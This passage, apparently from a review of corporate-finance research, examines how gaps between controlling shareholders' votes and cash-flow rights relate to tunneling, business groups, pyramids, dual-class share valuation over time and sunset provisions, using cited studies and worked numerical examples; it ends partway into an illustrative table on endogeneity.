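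When one company in a group overpays to merge with another, the controller gains if it owns a larger share of the target than of the buyer. Suppose a family owns 10% of the buyer and 50% of the target, and the buyer pays $20 million too much. The family loses $2 million through the buyer and gains $10 million through the target, for a net gain of $8 million. If the stakes were reversed, the family would lose $8 million. A company can make a similar transfer by selling new shares cheaply to another company in the group in which the family owns a larger stake.

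Bae, Kang and Kim (2002) studied mergers by Korean groups, and Baek, Kang and Lee (2006) studied Korean groups' private sales of securities. Economists often cite both as evidence of tunneling. Siegel and Choudhury object that studies of this kind rarely compare a company with its own past or with independent companies. They accept that such studies may show that many groups expropriate, but argue that they don't show that groups on average take more than other companies do.

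Liu and Magnan (2011), in *Self-dealing Regulations, Ownership Wedge, and Corporate Valuation*, studied 4,634 companies in 22 countries. They found that rules requiring disclosure and shareholder approval of self-dealing were associated with higher company value, but the association was weaker in companies with wide wedges.

### Pay, cash and investment in American dual-class companies

Blatant transfers are probably rarer in the United States, where minority shareholders have better legal protection. Controllers there may still benefit from high salaries, or from running a larger company than shareholders would want. *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2008) looked for such behavior in data from 1995 to 2003. In its largest sample, insiders had on average 67% of the votes and 39% of the profits. The table shows what happened when the ratio of insiders' votes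 to their share of profits was one standard deviation higher.

| Decision | Companies studied | Difference with a higher ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Holding cash | 503 | An extra dollar of cash is worth 8 cents less to shareholders |
| Chief executive's pay | 150 | $1.05 million more a year |
| Acquisitions | 189 | Buyer's share return is 1.0 percentage point lower over five days |
| Capital spending | 427 | An extra dollar of spending adds 27 cents less to shareholder value |

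Researchers use share prices to estimate how much investors value a company's cash and capital spending. For example, if companies whose cash rises by $10 million gain $9 million in market value compared with similar companies, investors are valuing each extra dollar of cash at 90 cents. A lower figure suggests that they expect managers to waste some of the cash.

The extra pay was large compared with the average of $3.5 million. It was larger when the chief executive belonged to the controlling group, as one would expect if controllers were paying themselves. But bad acquisitions may cost shareholders more. For a company worth $1 billion, a return one percentage point lower is a loss of about $10 million on a single deal, roughly ten years of the extra pay. This fits the theory that a controller with a small share of profits may do more harm by choosing bad projects than by taking money.

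The buyer's shares rose by an average of 1.4% around the announcement of these acquisitions, so a higher ratio mostly meant smaller gains and a somewhat greater chance of a loss. Controllers with a high ratio were also less willing to back out of a deal. Among the deals investors disliked most, the predicted chance of withdrawal was 9.3% where the ratio was in the lowest quarter of the sample and 0.6% where it was in the highest.

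Masulis and colleagues think it unlikely that insiders planning to enrich themselves first sold shares while keeping their votes, because the ratio of voting rights to cash-flow rights barely changed from year to year. They also got similar results when they used each company's ratio from the first year they observed it, and when they controlled for past profitability, a rough measure of managers' ability.

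Adams and Ferreira point out a more basic limitation, also seen in the valuation studies. Masulis and colleagues did not enter insiders' voting rights and cash-flow rights as separate variables, so the four results could come from insiders having too many votes or from their owning too little.

One of Masulis and colleagues' checks suggests that ownership matters more than votes. All four effects were larger in companies where insiders had at least half the votes. In those companies, insiders' votes can vary only between 50% and 100%, so very high ratios must come from small profit shares. Insiders' control is also already secure, and in the standard diversion model extra votes make no difference once control is secure. This evidence is indirect, but it agrees with what most of the valuation studies found about ownership.

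### What buyers pay for control

If control brings private benefits, people should be willing to pay for it. Suppose a buyer pays $14 a share for a controlling block of 40 shares in a company with 100 shares, and the other shares trade at $10 afterwards. The buyer has paid $160 more than the block's market value, or 16% of the company's value. Presumably the buyer expects at least $160 of benefits that the other shareholders won't get.

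Researchers can also compare two classes of share in one company that pay the same dividends but have different votes. Luigi Zingales proposed measuring the premium as

(P_A − P_B) / (P_B − r × P_A)

where P_A is the price of the high-vote share, P_B is the price of the low-vote share, and r is the low-vote share's votes as a fraction of the high-vote share's. The formula assumes that each price is the sum of a claim on profits and a payment for votes. Dividing one expression by the other leaves the value of the high-vote share's votes as a fraction of the value of its claim on profits. If a share with ten votes costs $10.50 and a share with one vote costs $10, r is 0.1 and the premium is 0.50 / 8.95, or about 5.6%.

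Dyck and Zingales (2004) and Nenova (2003) compared the price of control across countries. Researchers usually interpret such premiums as reflecting private benefits. Masulis and colleagues tested this interpretation on American companies with both classes of share listed, where the premium averaged 3.6%. It was higher in companies that paid their chief executives more than the companies' size, performance and other characteristics would predict. It was not significantly related to how investors reacted to a company's acquisitions, though that test had only 58 observations.

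Levit, Malenko and Maug (2026), in *The Voting Premium*, doubt that these prices measure private benefits well. In their model, a company has one large shareholder without a majority and many small shareholders who disagree about a proposal. The shareholders trade shares and then vote. Buying shares gives the large shareholder more votes and removes some of the opposition, because the strongest opponents value their shares least and are the most willing to sell.

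The premium in this model is the value to the large shareholder of one more vote, minus the effect of buying more shares on their price. Once the large shareholder has enough votes to decide the outcome, another vote is worth nothing and the premium is zero, so a firm can have a powerful shareholder and no voting premium. The premium can even be negative. If the small shareholders want the same result as the large one but feel more strongly about it, each purchase makes them value their own shares more, and the large shareholder has to pay more for the next one.

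A higher premium can also accompany better outcomes for small shareholders, for example when a proposal needs a supermajority. Levit and colleagues conclude that the premium is probably not a good measure of conflict between large and small shareholders. Their account fits the results of studies that infer the value of votes from the fees for borrowing shares, or from the fall in price once it is too late to buy a vote for the next meeting. These studies tend to find that votes are worth almost nothing.

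The model has no controlling shareholder, so it does not directly describe most companies with a wedge, but its reasoning seems to apply even more strongly to them. If a founder has 67% of the votes and takes $10 million a year from the company, an outsider who buys 1% of the votes cannot stop the founder or get a share of the money. The listed high-vote shares might then trade at almost no premium. The average premium of 3.6% is therefore weak evidence that private benefits in American dual-class companies are small.

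Changes in the premium are hard to interpret too. Kim and Michaely found that it was about 3.8 percentage points higher in dual-class companies that had been listed for more than about twelve years than in younger ones, and inferred that private benefits grow as companies age. Adams and Ferreira note that the difference could equally mean that insiders had sold enough of their shares for votes to become contestable.

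This problem affects the price of a whole controlling block less, because the buyer pays for control rather than for one more vote. But the price may still understate private benefits if the seller has few other potential buyers. A buyer who expects $200 of private benefits will not pay the full $200 if nobody else is bidding.

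## Business groups where markets and courts are weak

Some economists think the wedge is mostly a side effect of business groups, which are useful where capital markets are thin and courts are slow. In those conditions, a new company may struggle to raise money, hire good managers or get strangers to trust its promises. A family that already runs several companies can supply the money, managers and trust from inside its group. Tarun Khanna and Krishna Palepu made this argument in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1997, and the missing markets and services became known as *institutional voids*. Nathaniel Leff had made a similar case in 1978.

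A business group can make up for weak markets and courts in three ways. It can use one company's profits to finance another that outside investors would not fund. It can train managers and move them between companies in a country with few business schools. And if it has a reputation to protect, it can reassure customers and foreign partners who cannot rely on courts to enforce contracts. If so, the fair comparison for a group company with a wedge may be a company that could not have started without the group.

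Family groups are more common in poorer countries. Masulis, Pham and Zein (2011), in *Family Business Groups around the World*, traced the owners of 28,635 listed companies in 45 countries, mostly as of 2002. They counted two or more listed companies controlled by one family as a group.

| Country | Listed companies in family groups | Share of stock market value |
|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka | 67% | 44% |
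| Chile | 46% | 45% |
| India | 29% | 23% |
| South Korea | 21% | 57% |
| Singapore | 11% | 41% |
| United States | 3% | 3% |
| United Kingdom | 2% | 2% |

Of the three voids, only scarce capital seems to explain these differences. Groups were more common where capital was scarce, whether Masulis and colleagues measured scarcity by domestic savings, the funds of institutional investors or political instability. Where savings were 10 percentage points higher relative to GDP, the share of listed companies in family groups was about 8 points lower, though savings had no clear relation to the groups' share of market value. Neither the quality of business education nor an index of investor protection that included the rule of law made a significant difference. The second result fits poorly with both the voids account and the view that families build groups mainly to exploit weak laws, but with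 only 44 countries in these regressions, a real effect could easily go undetected. Powerful groups might also be a cause of scarce capital, if they use political influence to hold back the markets that would finance their rivals.

### Group companies and independent companies

If business groups make up for weak markets and courts, their members should do better than similar independent companies. *Is Group Affiliation Profitable in Emerging Markets?* (Khanna and Palepu, 2000) found that in India this depended on how diversified the group was. Profits and share values fell as a group spread into more industries, then rose beyond a threshold. Members of the most diversified groups did better than independent companies. One explanation is that a small group bears the cost of running unrelated businesses without being large enough to replace a capital or labor market.

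However, Khanna and Palepu found no systematic difference between group and independent companies in how closely investment followed a company's own cash flow. If groups were moving capital to where it was needed, a member's investment should have depended less on its own cash than an independent company's did. The gains in India may therefore have come from something other than moving capital between members.

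Evidence from other emerging markets is mixed. Khanna and Rivkin (2001), in *Estimating the performance effects of business groups in emerging markets*, found that group membership raised the average member's profitability in several of the countries they examined. Khanna and Yafeh later found that the relationship was inconsistent across 12 emerging markets.

*The Benefits and Costs of Group Affiliation* (Claessens, Fan and Lang, 2002) covers 1,971 companies in nine East Asian economies from 1994 to 1996, 68% of which belonged to groups. After controlling for age, growth, size and financial health, it found that group membership made almost no difference to q (−0.008 outside Japan and +0.004 in Japan). But among group companies, an extra 10 percentage points of wedge went with a q about 0.06 lower, both in Japan and elsewhere. This is a little over half the effect in the East Asian regressions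 for 1996 described earlier.

Under the voids account, young, growing companies should gain the most from a group, because they have the most trouble raising money. Claessens and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Outside Japan, the benefit of membership, measured in q, rose by 0.16 for each decade since a company's listing, but only in companies with a wedge. This suggests that controllers with a wedge were supporting old companies at the expense of new ones. In Japan, older and slower-growing members gained whether or not there was a wedge.

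Companies that earned little relative to their interest payments also gained from group membership, again with or without a wedge. This result fits the voids account if groups were carrying good companies through bad years, as a bank should, but groups that kept hopeless companies alive would produce the same result.

In the largest comparison, which covered about 22,000 companies, Masulis and colleagues found that companies in family groups had a q 0.15 lower than companies outside groups and 0.22 lower than other family-controlled companies. Their return on assets was also lower, but in the full sample the difference was less than one percentage point and could have been due to chance. The discount in q was smaller in emerging markets than in rich ones, which fits the voids account because groups should be most useful where markets work worst.

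A discount does not show that groups harm their members. Companies that can raise money by themselves have little need of a group, so the independent companies may have been better from the start. Khanna and Yafeh emphasized this problem in their 2007 review of research on groups. When Masulis and colleagues modeled which companies join groups, the discount turned into a premium. The reversal depends on the assumption that company-specific risk affects q only by affecting whether a company joins a group. This assumption is doubtful because risky companies often have unusual growth prospects, and the controls for growth are crude.

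### Using one company's profits to start the next

The voids account explains why one family might run many companies, but not why it would own them through a pyramid. The family could hold each company directly, or put all the businesses in one company. Diversifying and using many companies are different choices. Mazumdar (2011), in *Studying Developing Country Business Groups*, points out that India's Grasim Industries made fiber, chemicals, cement, sponge iron and textiles within a single company, while the UB group had three separate companies brewing beer.

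Almeida and Wolfenzon (2005), in *A Theory of Pyramidal Ownership and Family Business Groups*, offer a reason why families build pyramids. Suppose a family owns half of company A, which has $60 million in cash. The family wants to start company B, which costs $100 million and will bring in $120 million. It can start B directly, using its half of A's cash ($30 million) and selling shares in B to outsiders. Or it can have A start B, so that all $60 million is available.

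Outsiders will pay only for the money they expect to receive. The family might divert half of B's $120 million in revenue where the law is weak, leaving $60 million for shareholders, but only a tenth where the law is strong, leaving $108 million.

| | Weak law | Strong law |
|---|---|---|
| Most the family can raise directly | $90 million | $138 million |
| Most it can raise through A | $120 million | $168 million |
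| Family's gain if it starts B directly | Cannot start B | $20 million |
| Family's gain if A starts B | $40 million | $16 million |
| Gain to A's other shareholders if A starts B | −$20 million | $4 million |

In general, the family's gain from using A is

(r − i) − (1 − α) × [(1 − d)r − i]

where r is B's revenue, i is its cost, d is the fraction diverted and α is the family's stake in A. The expression in square brackets is B's profit after diversion. If it is negative, the family prefers the pyramid, because A's other shareholders then bear part of the loss while the family keeps everything it diverts. If it is positive, the family would rather start B directly and not share the gain.

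Under weak law, A puts in $60 million and B raises the other $40 million from new investors. These investors need two-thirds of B's shares to break even, so A keeps a third, and the family, which owns half of A, gets a sixth of B's profits. The result is a wide wedge between the family's control and cash-flow rights, although nobody intended it. In the model, the family can freely issue shares with unequal votes, so it never needs a pyramid to keep control.

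This explanation competes with the usual one for pyramids, but it hardly excuses the controllers. A's other shareholders lose $20 million, and the family chooses a pyramid because it expects diversion. If those shareholders anticipate the diversion, they pay less for A's shares at the start. They may not always be able to anticipate it. Italcementi, the first company in Italy's Pesenti group, dates from 1865, but the family began building its pyramid only in 1945.

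The financing advantage can also keep out better owners. Suppose an entrepreneur with no money could generate $150 million from B. Under weak law, outsiders would pay only $75 million for the shares, so the entrepreneur cannot start B and the less able family does. Under strong law, outsiders would pay up to $135 million, and the family's cash would no longer matter. If A has a lot of cash, the family may also make B too large, since other people pay part of the cost.

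Some pyramids are hard to explain as devices for control. Almeida and Wolfenzon cite a study of German companies in pyramids, in which 69% of the controllers could have had the same degree of control by holding their shares directly. In Chilean groups, controllers had an average of 57% of the profits, more than they needed for a majority. In Italy, non-voting shares alone would have let a family control four times the capital it owned. The De Benedetti group's pyramid achieved a ratio above ten, but the Pirelli group's achieved less than two, which makes it hard to explain as a way to gain control.

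Differences within groups also fit the theory, because the wedge was associated with lower value only where it came without much new financing. Masulis and colleagues found that within pyramids, q rose by about 0.05 with each layer down, although the family's share of the profits shrank. The gain was concentrated in bottom companies with high capital spending, whose q was 0.13 higher than that of companies further up. Dual-class shares and cross-holdings, which add votes without bringing in much new money, were each associated with a q about 0.12 lower.

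*The Structure and Formation of Business Groups* (Almeida, Park and colleagues, 2009) found that low profitability helped predict which companies families in Korea placed in pyramids. *Why Do Family Business Groups Expand by Creating New Public Firms?* (Masulis, Pham and Zein, 2017) found that groups in 44 countries used internal capital to develop hard-to-finance projects, which later raised money from the public.

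India fits less well. Of the 59 Indian family groups in the 2002 data, 37 had no listed company that controlled another, though this count excludes pyramids built from unlisted companies. According to Mazumdar, banks and financial institutions had supplied over three-quarters of Indian companies' external funds for three decades. Families contributed little of their own capital. Retained profits may still have helped group companies borrow, but Indian groups can't simply have been replacing a missing source of finance.

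### Why a controller might rescue a company

Groups may also act as insurance, since controllers sometimes prop up companies in trouble. Friedman and colleagues argue that the weak laws that make tunneling possible can also give controllers a reason to prop companies up.

Suppose a company will fail without $10 million. If it survives, it will generate $28 million, and its controller has a right to 20% of the profits. With strong laws the controller would receive $5.6 million, which is less than the rescue would cost. With weak laws the controller might divert $8 million and then receive 20% of the remaining $20 million, or $12 million in total. The controller would then pay for the rescue because of the money that can be diverted later, and the other shareholders would get $16 million instead of nothing. Friedman and colleagues add that debt can commit a controller to help, because an indebted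 company can't survive a bad year without support.

However, if the $10 million comes from a sister company in which the controller receives only 10% of the profits, that company's other shareholders bear $9 million of the cost, so the wedge determines who pays for the insurance.

Obata (2002), in *Pyramid Business Groups in East Asia*, studied 1,048 companies in eight countries during the 1990s. Belonging to a group raised the value of distressed companies where investor protection was weak, and the effect faded as protection improved. Membership helped companies near the top of a pyramid, where the family's share of votes was close to its share of profits, but hurt those with a wide wedge between the two. Good news about companies at the bottom of a pyramid raised the value of those at the top, and bad news about companies at the top lowered the value of those at the bottom.

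Indonesia's Nursalim family was entitled to about 45% of the profits of the tire maker Gadjah Tunggal and 22% of those of BDNI Capital, a financial company one layer below. In 1996, the ratio of market to book value was about average for its industry at Gadjah Tunggal and well above average at BDNI Capital. By 1999, Gadjah Tunggal's ratio was 3.02, compared with an industry average of 1.85, while BDNI Capital's was 0.15, compared with 0.17. A comparison of two companies proves little, and a financial company might have collapsed in the Asian financial crisis whatever the family's share of its profits.

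Indian evidence points the other way. Kali and Sarkar (2005), in *Diversification, Propping and Monitoring*, concluded that in companies where the controller had a below-median share of the profits, the groups' advantage came from propping. Where that share was above the median, the advantage came mainly from directors who sat on several of the group's boards. Controllers who cared only about their share of the profits would prop up the companies where that share was larger. Perhaps controllers rescue companies they hope to divert money from later, as in the example above. But Siegel and Choudhury found that one company's good year did not systematically benefit others within Indian groups, so it is uncertain how much money moved into or out of these companies.

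### Do groups shrink when markets improve?

The voids account makes a prediction about time. As banks, stock markets and courts get better, groups should become less useful and eventually smaller.

Evidence from Chile partly supports this. In *The future of business groups in emerging markets*, Khanna and Palepu (2000) followed Chilean groups from 1988 to 1996. Over that period, the level of diversification a group needed before it benefited from diversifying rose, and the other benefits of group membership declined. Yet family groups still included nearly half of Chile's listed companies in 2002.

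Contrary to the prediction, Siegel and Choudhury found that Indian groups grew larger and more diversified after the country liberalized its economy and reformed corporate governance. Reliance, for example, was already one of India's largest groups through textiles and petrochemicals, but expanded into power, telecoms, retail and finance only in the 1990s and later. Kali and Sarkar found that group companies were still worth more than independent ones ten years into the reforms, but that diversification did not explain the difference.

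Defenders of the voids account can reply that reforms on paper take time to fill voids, and that liberalization opened new industries to whoever had money ready. A more recent paper, *Crises as Opportunities for Growth*, gives this some support. It finds that groups use internal capital to gain on rivals during crises, but only in emerging markets, where the rivals have chronic trouble raising money. Siegel and Choudhury prefer a different explanation, that Indian groups invested the most in research and the skills needed to combine inputs in new ways. That would give groups a reason to keep growing after capital markets improved.

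Belonging to a group can also make it harder for a company to raise outside capital. Khanna and Palepu, in *Emerging Market Business Groups, Foreign Investors, and Corporate Governance*, found that group companies were less likely than independent ones to attract foreign institutional investors. Among groups, these investors tended to choose those with fewer financial dealings between member companies.

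## Dual-class companies followed over time

Researchers can use American dual-class companies to test whether a wedge does more harm as a company ages, because each has a public listing date and some later switch to or from one share, one vote. By Adams and Ferreira's count, about 10% of the companies that listed in the United States in 2000 gave some shares more votes than others, compared with about 35% of those that listed in 2025.

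*The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2026) puts the 2025 figure at over 40%. Both figures rely on economist Jay Ritter's list, so the difference probably comes from which companies they count. Adams and Ferreira leave out "Up-C" companies, whose insiders hold their economic stake through a partnership rather than shares. These companies usually have a second class of voting shares, so including them raises the percentage. Kim and colleagues do not list them among their exclusions. Shell companies that raise money to buy a business make an even bigger difference in some years. For 2020 and 2021, Adams and Ferreira's figure is just under 40% in their main sample and near 60% when they count every listing.

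In the 1990s, dual-class companies were often family businesses or media firms. Until about 2015, technology companies were no more likely than others to list with dual-class shares, but by 2023 about two-thirds of them did. Studies of different decades therefore cover different mixes of industries.

### A premium that fades

Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued in 2017 that unequal voting becomes more harmful as a company ages. A founder's vision may be worth protecting in a young company, but it matters less once the founder has carried it out. Founders also tend to sell shares while keeping their votes, which widens the wedge.

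Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste tested this in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2022; journal version 2024), using companies that listed between 1980 and 2019. They paired each of 563 dual-class companies with a similarly profitable single-class company in the same industry that had listed within two years of it and had between half and twice its assets. The table shows the average Tobin's q of each group.

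| Year-end after listing | Dual-class | Single-class | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.20 | 2.81 | +0.39 |
| Third | 2.40 | 2.22 | +0.18 |
| Fifth | 2.10 | 2.10 | 0.00 |
| Seventh | 1.76 | 2.06 | −0.30 |
| Ninth and later | 1.72 | 1.89 | −0.17 |

After controlling for size, profitability, debt and other characteristics, dual-class companies had an estimated premium of about 0.3 in the first year and a discount of about 0.2 from the seventh year on. Simple averages for all listed companies, without matching, show no premium at any age, because dual-class companies are typically larger and older when they list and belong to different industries.

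The later rows of the table also cover far fewer companies. Of the 559 dual-class companies with data in the first year, only 255 remained in the seventh. The rest had merged, failed, given up their dual-class shares or listed too recently. Cremers and colleagues did not limit their comparison to changes within each company, so some of the decline may come from changes in the mix of companies.

The same problem affects their evidence on the wedge. Insiders' average wedge widened from 15 percentage points at the first year-end to 23 points at the eighth. By the fifth, it had widened by 5.3 points among all remaining companies, but by only 2.5 points among the 251 with complete data for all five years. More than half of the early widening therefore seems to come from companies with narrow wedges dropping out.

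A founder's wedge can also widen when other holders of high-vote shares sell them. In 2005 Larry Page and Sergey Brin had 55.6% of Google's votes and 26.3% of its equity, a wedge of 29 points. By early 2014 they had 55.7% of the votes and 13.9% of the equity, a wedge of 42 points. They had sold 26 million of their ten-vote shares, but a ten-vote share becomes a one-vote share when its holder sells it, so these sales alone would have narrowed the wedge to 27 points. Other holders had sold 33 million ten-vote shares, which raised the founders' share of the remaining votes. Those sales alone would have widened the wedge to about 45 points.

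Cremers and colleagues then asked whether a widening wedge lowered value. By the seventh and eighth years, q had fallen by 0.49 relative to single-class companies at dual-class companies whose wedge had widened, compared with 0.20 at those whose wedge had not. They take this as support for the view that wider wedges make controllers behave worse. However, the difference between the two estimates is no larger than the standard error of the second, so it could easily be due to chance.

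The early premium was largest in companies with young founders. Dual-class companies with a founder under 50 in a top position at listing had a q 0.57 higher over the first six years than single-class companies without a founder in charge. It then fell by 1.13. Companies with older founders had no significant premium. Young founders may have plans that need protection from impatient shareholders, but investors may also have been too excited about them, as Cremers and colleagues acknowledge. In the first three years after listing, sales grew by 42% a year in the dual-class companies and 40% in the single-class ones. Cremers and colleagues use this to argue that the dual-class companies did not start with better prospects, but the similar growth is also little evidence that the founders' plans were working.

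Johnson, Karpoff and Yi found a similar pattern in single-class companies, which have no wedge. Takeover defenses in these companies were associated with higher value in the first four years after listing and lower value later. Protection from removal may therefore explain more of the aging effect than the controller's shrinking share of the profits does.

*What's in a vote* (Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter, 2008) found that dual-class companies traded at lower prices relative to fundamentals such as earnings than single-class companies did, both at listing and for at least five years afterwards. Shareholders did not earn unusually low returns after listing, so they seem to have paid about the right price. According to Adams and Ferreira, the sample covered 2,622 companies that listed between 1990 and 1998, of which 253 were dual-class. The dual-class companies included many subsidiaries that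 a parent company had partly sold off and few founder-led technology companies.

Both results could be right if there are two kinds of dual-class company, one that starts with a premium and loses it and another that trades at a discount throughout. Xu (2018) suggested this in comments on an early draft of *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuations*, by Cremers and colleagues. Xu wondered whether the first kind were mostly technology companies and the second old family businesses in industries such as tobacco and media.

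Xu also questioned whether to count a company's age from its listing, since founders sell shares and become less essential well before then. In American data, counting from founding instead made little difference. Elsewhere, the relative value of dual-class companies was significantly lower among those founded long ago, but not among those listed long ago.

### Founders who expect to be removed

Following companies from their listing still means comparing founders who chose unequal voting with founders who did not. Kim and colleagues instead studied companies that changed their voting rules after listing. A single-class company adopts dual-class shares through a *recapitalization*, and a dual-class company returns to one share, one vote through a *unification*. They found about 230 recapitalizations and 350 unifications in company filings, investment manuals and news reports from 1971 to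 2022.

They start from a model in which a founder's early effort makes the company productive. Once the founder has made that effort, the other shareholders no longer need the founder, and under one share, one vote they can remove the founder before any diversion takes place. A founder who expects this will make less effort. Dual-class shares guarantee the founder's position, but the founder then diverts a growing fraction of the profits. After t years this fraction is

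b = φ(1 − e^(−τt))

where φ is the most the founder will ever divert and τ is the speed at which the founder becomes entrenched.

Suppose φ is 30% and τ is 10% a year. Diversion then starts at zero, reaches 15% of profits after seven years and slowly approaches 30%. If investors' discount rate is 5 percentage points above the growth rate of profits, diversion takes 20% of the present value of future profits. Suppose also that the founder keeps 20% of the shares and values each diverted dollar at 55 cents.

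For each extra dollar of present value, the founder of the dual-class company gets 20% of the 80 cents that shareholders receive and 55% of the 20 cents diverted, or 27 cents in total. Under one share, one vote, the founder gets only 20 cents. Effort in the model is proportional to this reward, so the dual-class company is 35% more productive. At first, shareholders have a claim on 80% of profits that are 35% larger, so their shares are worth 8% more than those of the single-class company. As diversion increases, this premium shrinks, disappears after about nine years, and eventually becomes a discount of 5.5%.

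The model depends on shareholders removing founders when they have the votes to do it. Adams and Ferreira found that founders last about as long in single-class companies as in dual-class ones, which casts some doubt on this. Kim and colleagues suggest that single-class shareholders may instead keep the founder and limit the diversion, which would have a similar effect on the founder's effort.

### Companies that changed their voting rules

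Kim and colleagues tested the model with a difference-in-differences design, comparing changes in q at 186 companies that recapitalized with changes at companies in the same industries that kept a single class of shares. The comparison ran from five years before the recapitalization to eleven years after it. Before the recapitalization, q moved similarly in both groups. In the year of the recapitalization, it rose by 0.21 at the companies that switched, relative to the others, or about 10% of the average single-class q. It stayed higher for about five years, and the gain was essentially gone by the tenth.

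The model predicts an eventual discount. None appeared over eleven years, though that may be too short a period to see one. The early gain also depends somewhat on which companies are used for comparison. When each company that switched was compared with a closely matched one that did not, the average gain over the first four years fell to 0.14 and was no longer statistically significant.

The effect on innovation lasted longer. Kim and colleagues used citations to a company's patents as a rough measure of the founder's effort, and citations kept rising after recapitalizations. Eight to eleven years later, the companies that had switched were 13 percentage points more likely than the others to produce patents that later inventors cited. This result is central to their argument that voting rules, and not just the kind of founder who chooses them, affect value, because in their model differences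 between founders could produce a fading premium only if dual-class founders made less effort.

If the model is right, voting rules should matter most where founders' investments are useful only in their own company. As predicted, the gain in q over the first four years was larger in industries with specialized equipment and workers, at 0.34 compared with 0.03 elsewhere. Contrary to the prediction, the gain in patent citations eight to eleven years after recapitalization was larger in the less specialized industries.

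Kim and colleagues also measured how share prices moved, relative to the market, from three days before each announcement to three days after it. They had data on 116 recapitalizations and 61 unifications.

| Announcement | Company listed for 12 years or less | Company listed for longer |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting dual-class shares | +2.9% | −0.6% |
| Returning to one share, one vote | −0.3% | +4.9% |

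The model predicts the contrast between young and old companies, which is statistically significant in both rows. The sizes of the share price changes are harder to reconcile with the changes in q. If a recapitalization makes a company 10% more valuable, investors who understand this should push the share price up by at least 10%, but even young companies gained only 2.9%. Investors may have been slow to see the benefits, or companies may tend to recapitalize when other good news is on the way.

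The results for unifications conflict more seriously. Four to seven years after a unification, q was 0.67 lower relative to companies that stayed dual-class, although share prices had risen when older companies announced the change. Smart and colleagues also found significant gains in value when companies unified their shares. Cremers and colleagues found that q rose by an average of 0.14 in the year of unification, but this is the change from one year-end to the next, with no comparison group. Kim and colleagues had a comparison group, but it was small, which makes their estimates less precise.

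Until 1986 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) did not allow its companies to adopt dual-class shares, while the American Stock Exchange and Nasdaq did. Hostile takeovers were becoming more common in the early 1980s, so companies on all three exchanges had reason to want protection, but NYSE companies could not get it this way. Kim and colleagues used this difference to compare 22 companies that adopted dual-class shares on the other two exchanges with 22 similar NYSE companies. Over the first five quarters q rose by a statistically insignificant 0.08, but over the next seven it was about 0.28 higher.

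The rule explains why the New York companies did not recapitalize, but not why these 22 did when most other companies on their exchanges chose not to. The data also end in September 1986, so the test supports the early gain but cannot show whether it fades.

Some evidence suggests that older dual-class companies are less willing to cut back on investment. Kim and colleagues looked at companies with weak sales growth and measured how closely their capital spending followed Tobin's q. Young dual-class companies adjusted their spending about as much as single-class ones, but those listed for more than 12 years hardly adjusted it. The price premium on high-vote shares also rose by 9.6 percentage points between the youngest and oldest quarters of a company's life in the sample, though such premiums are a doubtful measure of private benefits.

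Recapitalizations can also have benefits without a visionary founder. Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka (2012), whose work Adams and Ferreira summarize, studied 142 mature American companies that recapitalized between 1978 and 1998. Insiders, often founding families, owned an average of 47% of the shares beforehand. Over the next three years, their share of the profits fell by 5 percentage points and their share of the votes rose by 13.

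Where insiders sold at least 2% of the company, profitability and capital spending rose relative to the industry. These companies also sold unrelated businesses and increased their risk from below the industry norm to about the norm. Families with most of their wealth in one company may have become bolder after selling some shares without losing control. Investors do not seem to have valued these changes much, since share prices barely moved on the announcements and q did not change significantly. The extra votes did not stop takeovers, and buyers had acquired about half of the companies by 2004, the same rate as for similar single-class companies.

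### Should unequal voting expire?

Even if dual-class shares become harmful with age, a founder may keep them, because the founder would bear the whole loss of control and get only part of the gain from giving them up. Page and Brin had 51% of the votes in Google's parent company and 11% of its equity in 2018. If moving to a single share class had made the company $10 billion more valuable, they would have gained about $1.1 billion and lost their voting majority.

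Few dual-class companies unify their shares. In Cremers and colleagues' full sample, 124 of 695 did so within nine years of listing, and the rate peaked between the fourth and sixth years. Adams and Ferreira cite Field and Lowry's finding that within five years, 30% of dual-class companies that a parent had partly sold off had unified, compared with 6% of similar companies with other origins.

Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore proposed that dual-class companies have a *sunset*, a charter clause that ends unequal voting after a set time or event. In their version, outside shareholders would vote after a fixed number of years on whether to keep the dual-class shares. Cremers and colleagues think their own evidence tends to support this, as long as the vote comes no earlier than the seventh year. In October 2018 the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large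 investors, asked the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq to require sunsets within seven years of listing.

Seven years is only an average. In two of Cremers and colleagues' three robustness checks, the discount did not appear until the ninth year. Xu doubted that one deadline could suit companies that list at different ages and in different industries.

Kim and colleagues object that sunsets weaken founders' incentives. If shareholders in the example above can remove the founder after seven years, diversion takes only 2.4% of the present value of profits, and the founder's reward for each extra dollar falls from 27 cents to just under 21. The company is then only 4% more productive than a single-class one, instead of 35%. Investors at the listing pay 1.7% more than they would for the single-class company, instead of 8% more. Ten years later, shareholders would be glad to remove a founder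 who had already done the work, but a founder who expected to be removed would have done less of it.

The loss of motivation is large in this example because the founder is working hard now for the benefits of diversion, and almost 90% of their value comes after the seventh year. Founders who care mainly about their shares or their products would lose much less motivation.

Some direct evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who found that q fell when companies without sunsets unified their shares but did not change when companies with sunsets did. They infer that founders facing a sunset had been making less effort all along, so there was less to lose at unification. But investors in companies with sunsets may have known that unification was coming and already allowed for it in the share price.

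A 2019 draft by Kim and Michaely was more favorable to sunsets. According to Adams and Ferreira, it reported that innovation deteriorated as dual-class companies aged, and it suggested sunsets that controllers cannot easily avoid, such as age limits or regular votes by holders of the low-vote shares. About two-thirds of the dual-class companies in the study already had a sunset. Most of these took effect only when the controller transferred shares or owned too few, so the controller could largely decide whether they ever applied.

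In Kim and colleagues' model, a shareholder vote would discourage founders at least as much as a fixed end date, because shareholders always want to remove a founder whose work is done. But actual founders often keep contributing for decades. Founders whose companies still needed them could expect to win a vote, so the prospect of one would mostly discourage those who doubted they would still be needed.

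## Whether the gap causes the losses

Controlling families and founders choose how to hold their companies, and whatever drives that choice may also affect what the companies are worth. Economists call this problem *endogeneity*. It could account for much of the discount on companies with a wedge, because if families use a wedge to hold their weaker companies, those companies can trade at a discount even when the families divert no money from them.

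Suppose some families control 100 companies, with 50% of the votes in each. Half the companies are strong, with a q of 1.3, and half are weak, with a q of 0.9. The families hold 50 companies directly, receiving 50% of the profits, and 50 through pyramids, receiving 25%. They prefer to hold the strong ones directly.

| | Strong companies | Weak companies | Average q |
|---|---|---|---|
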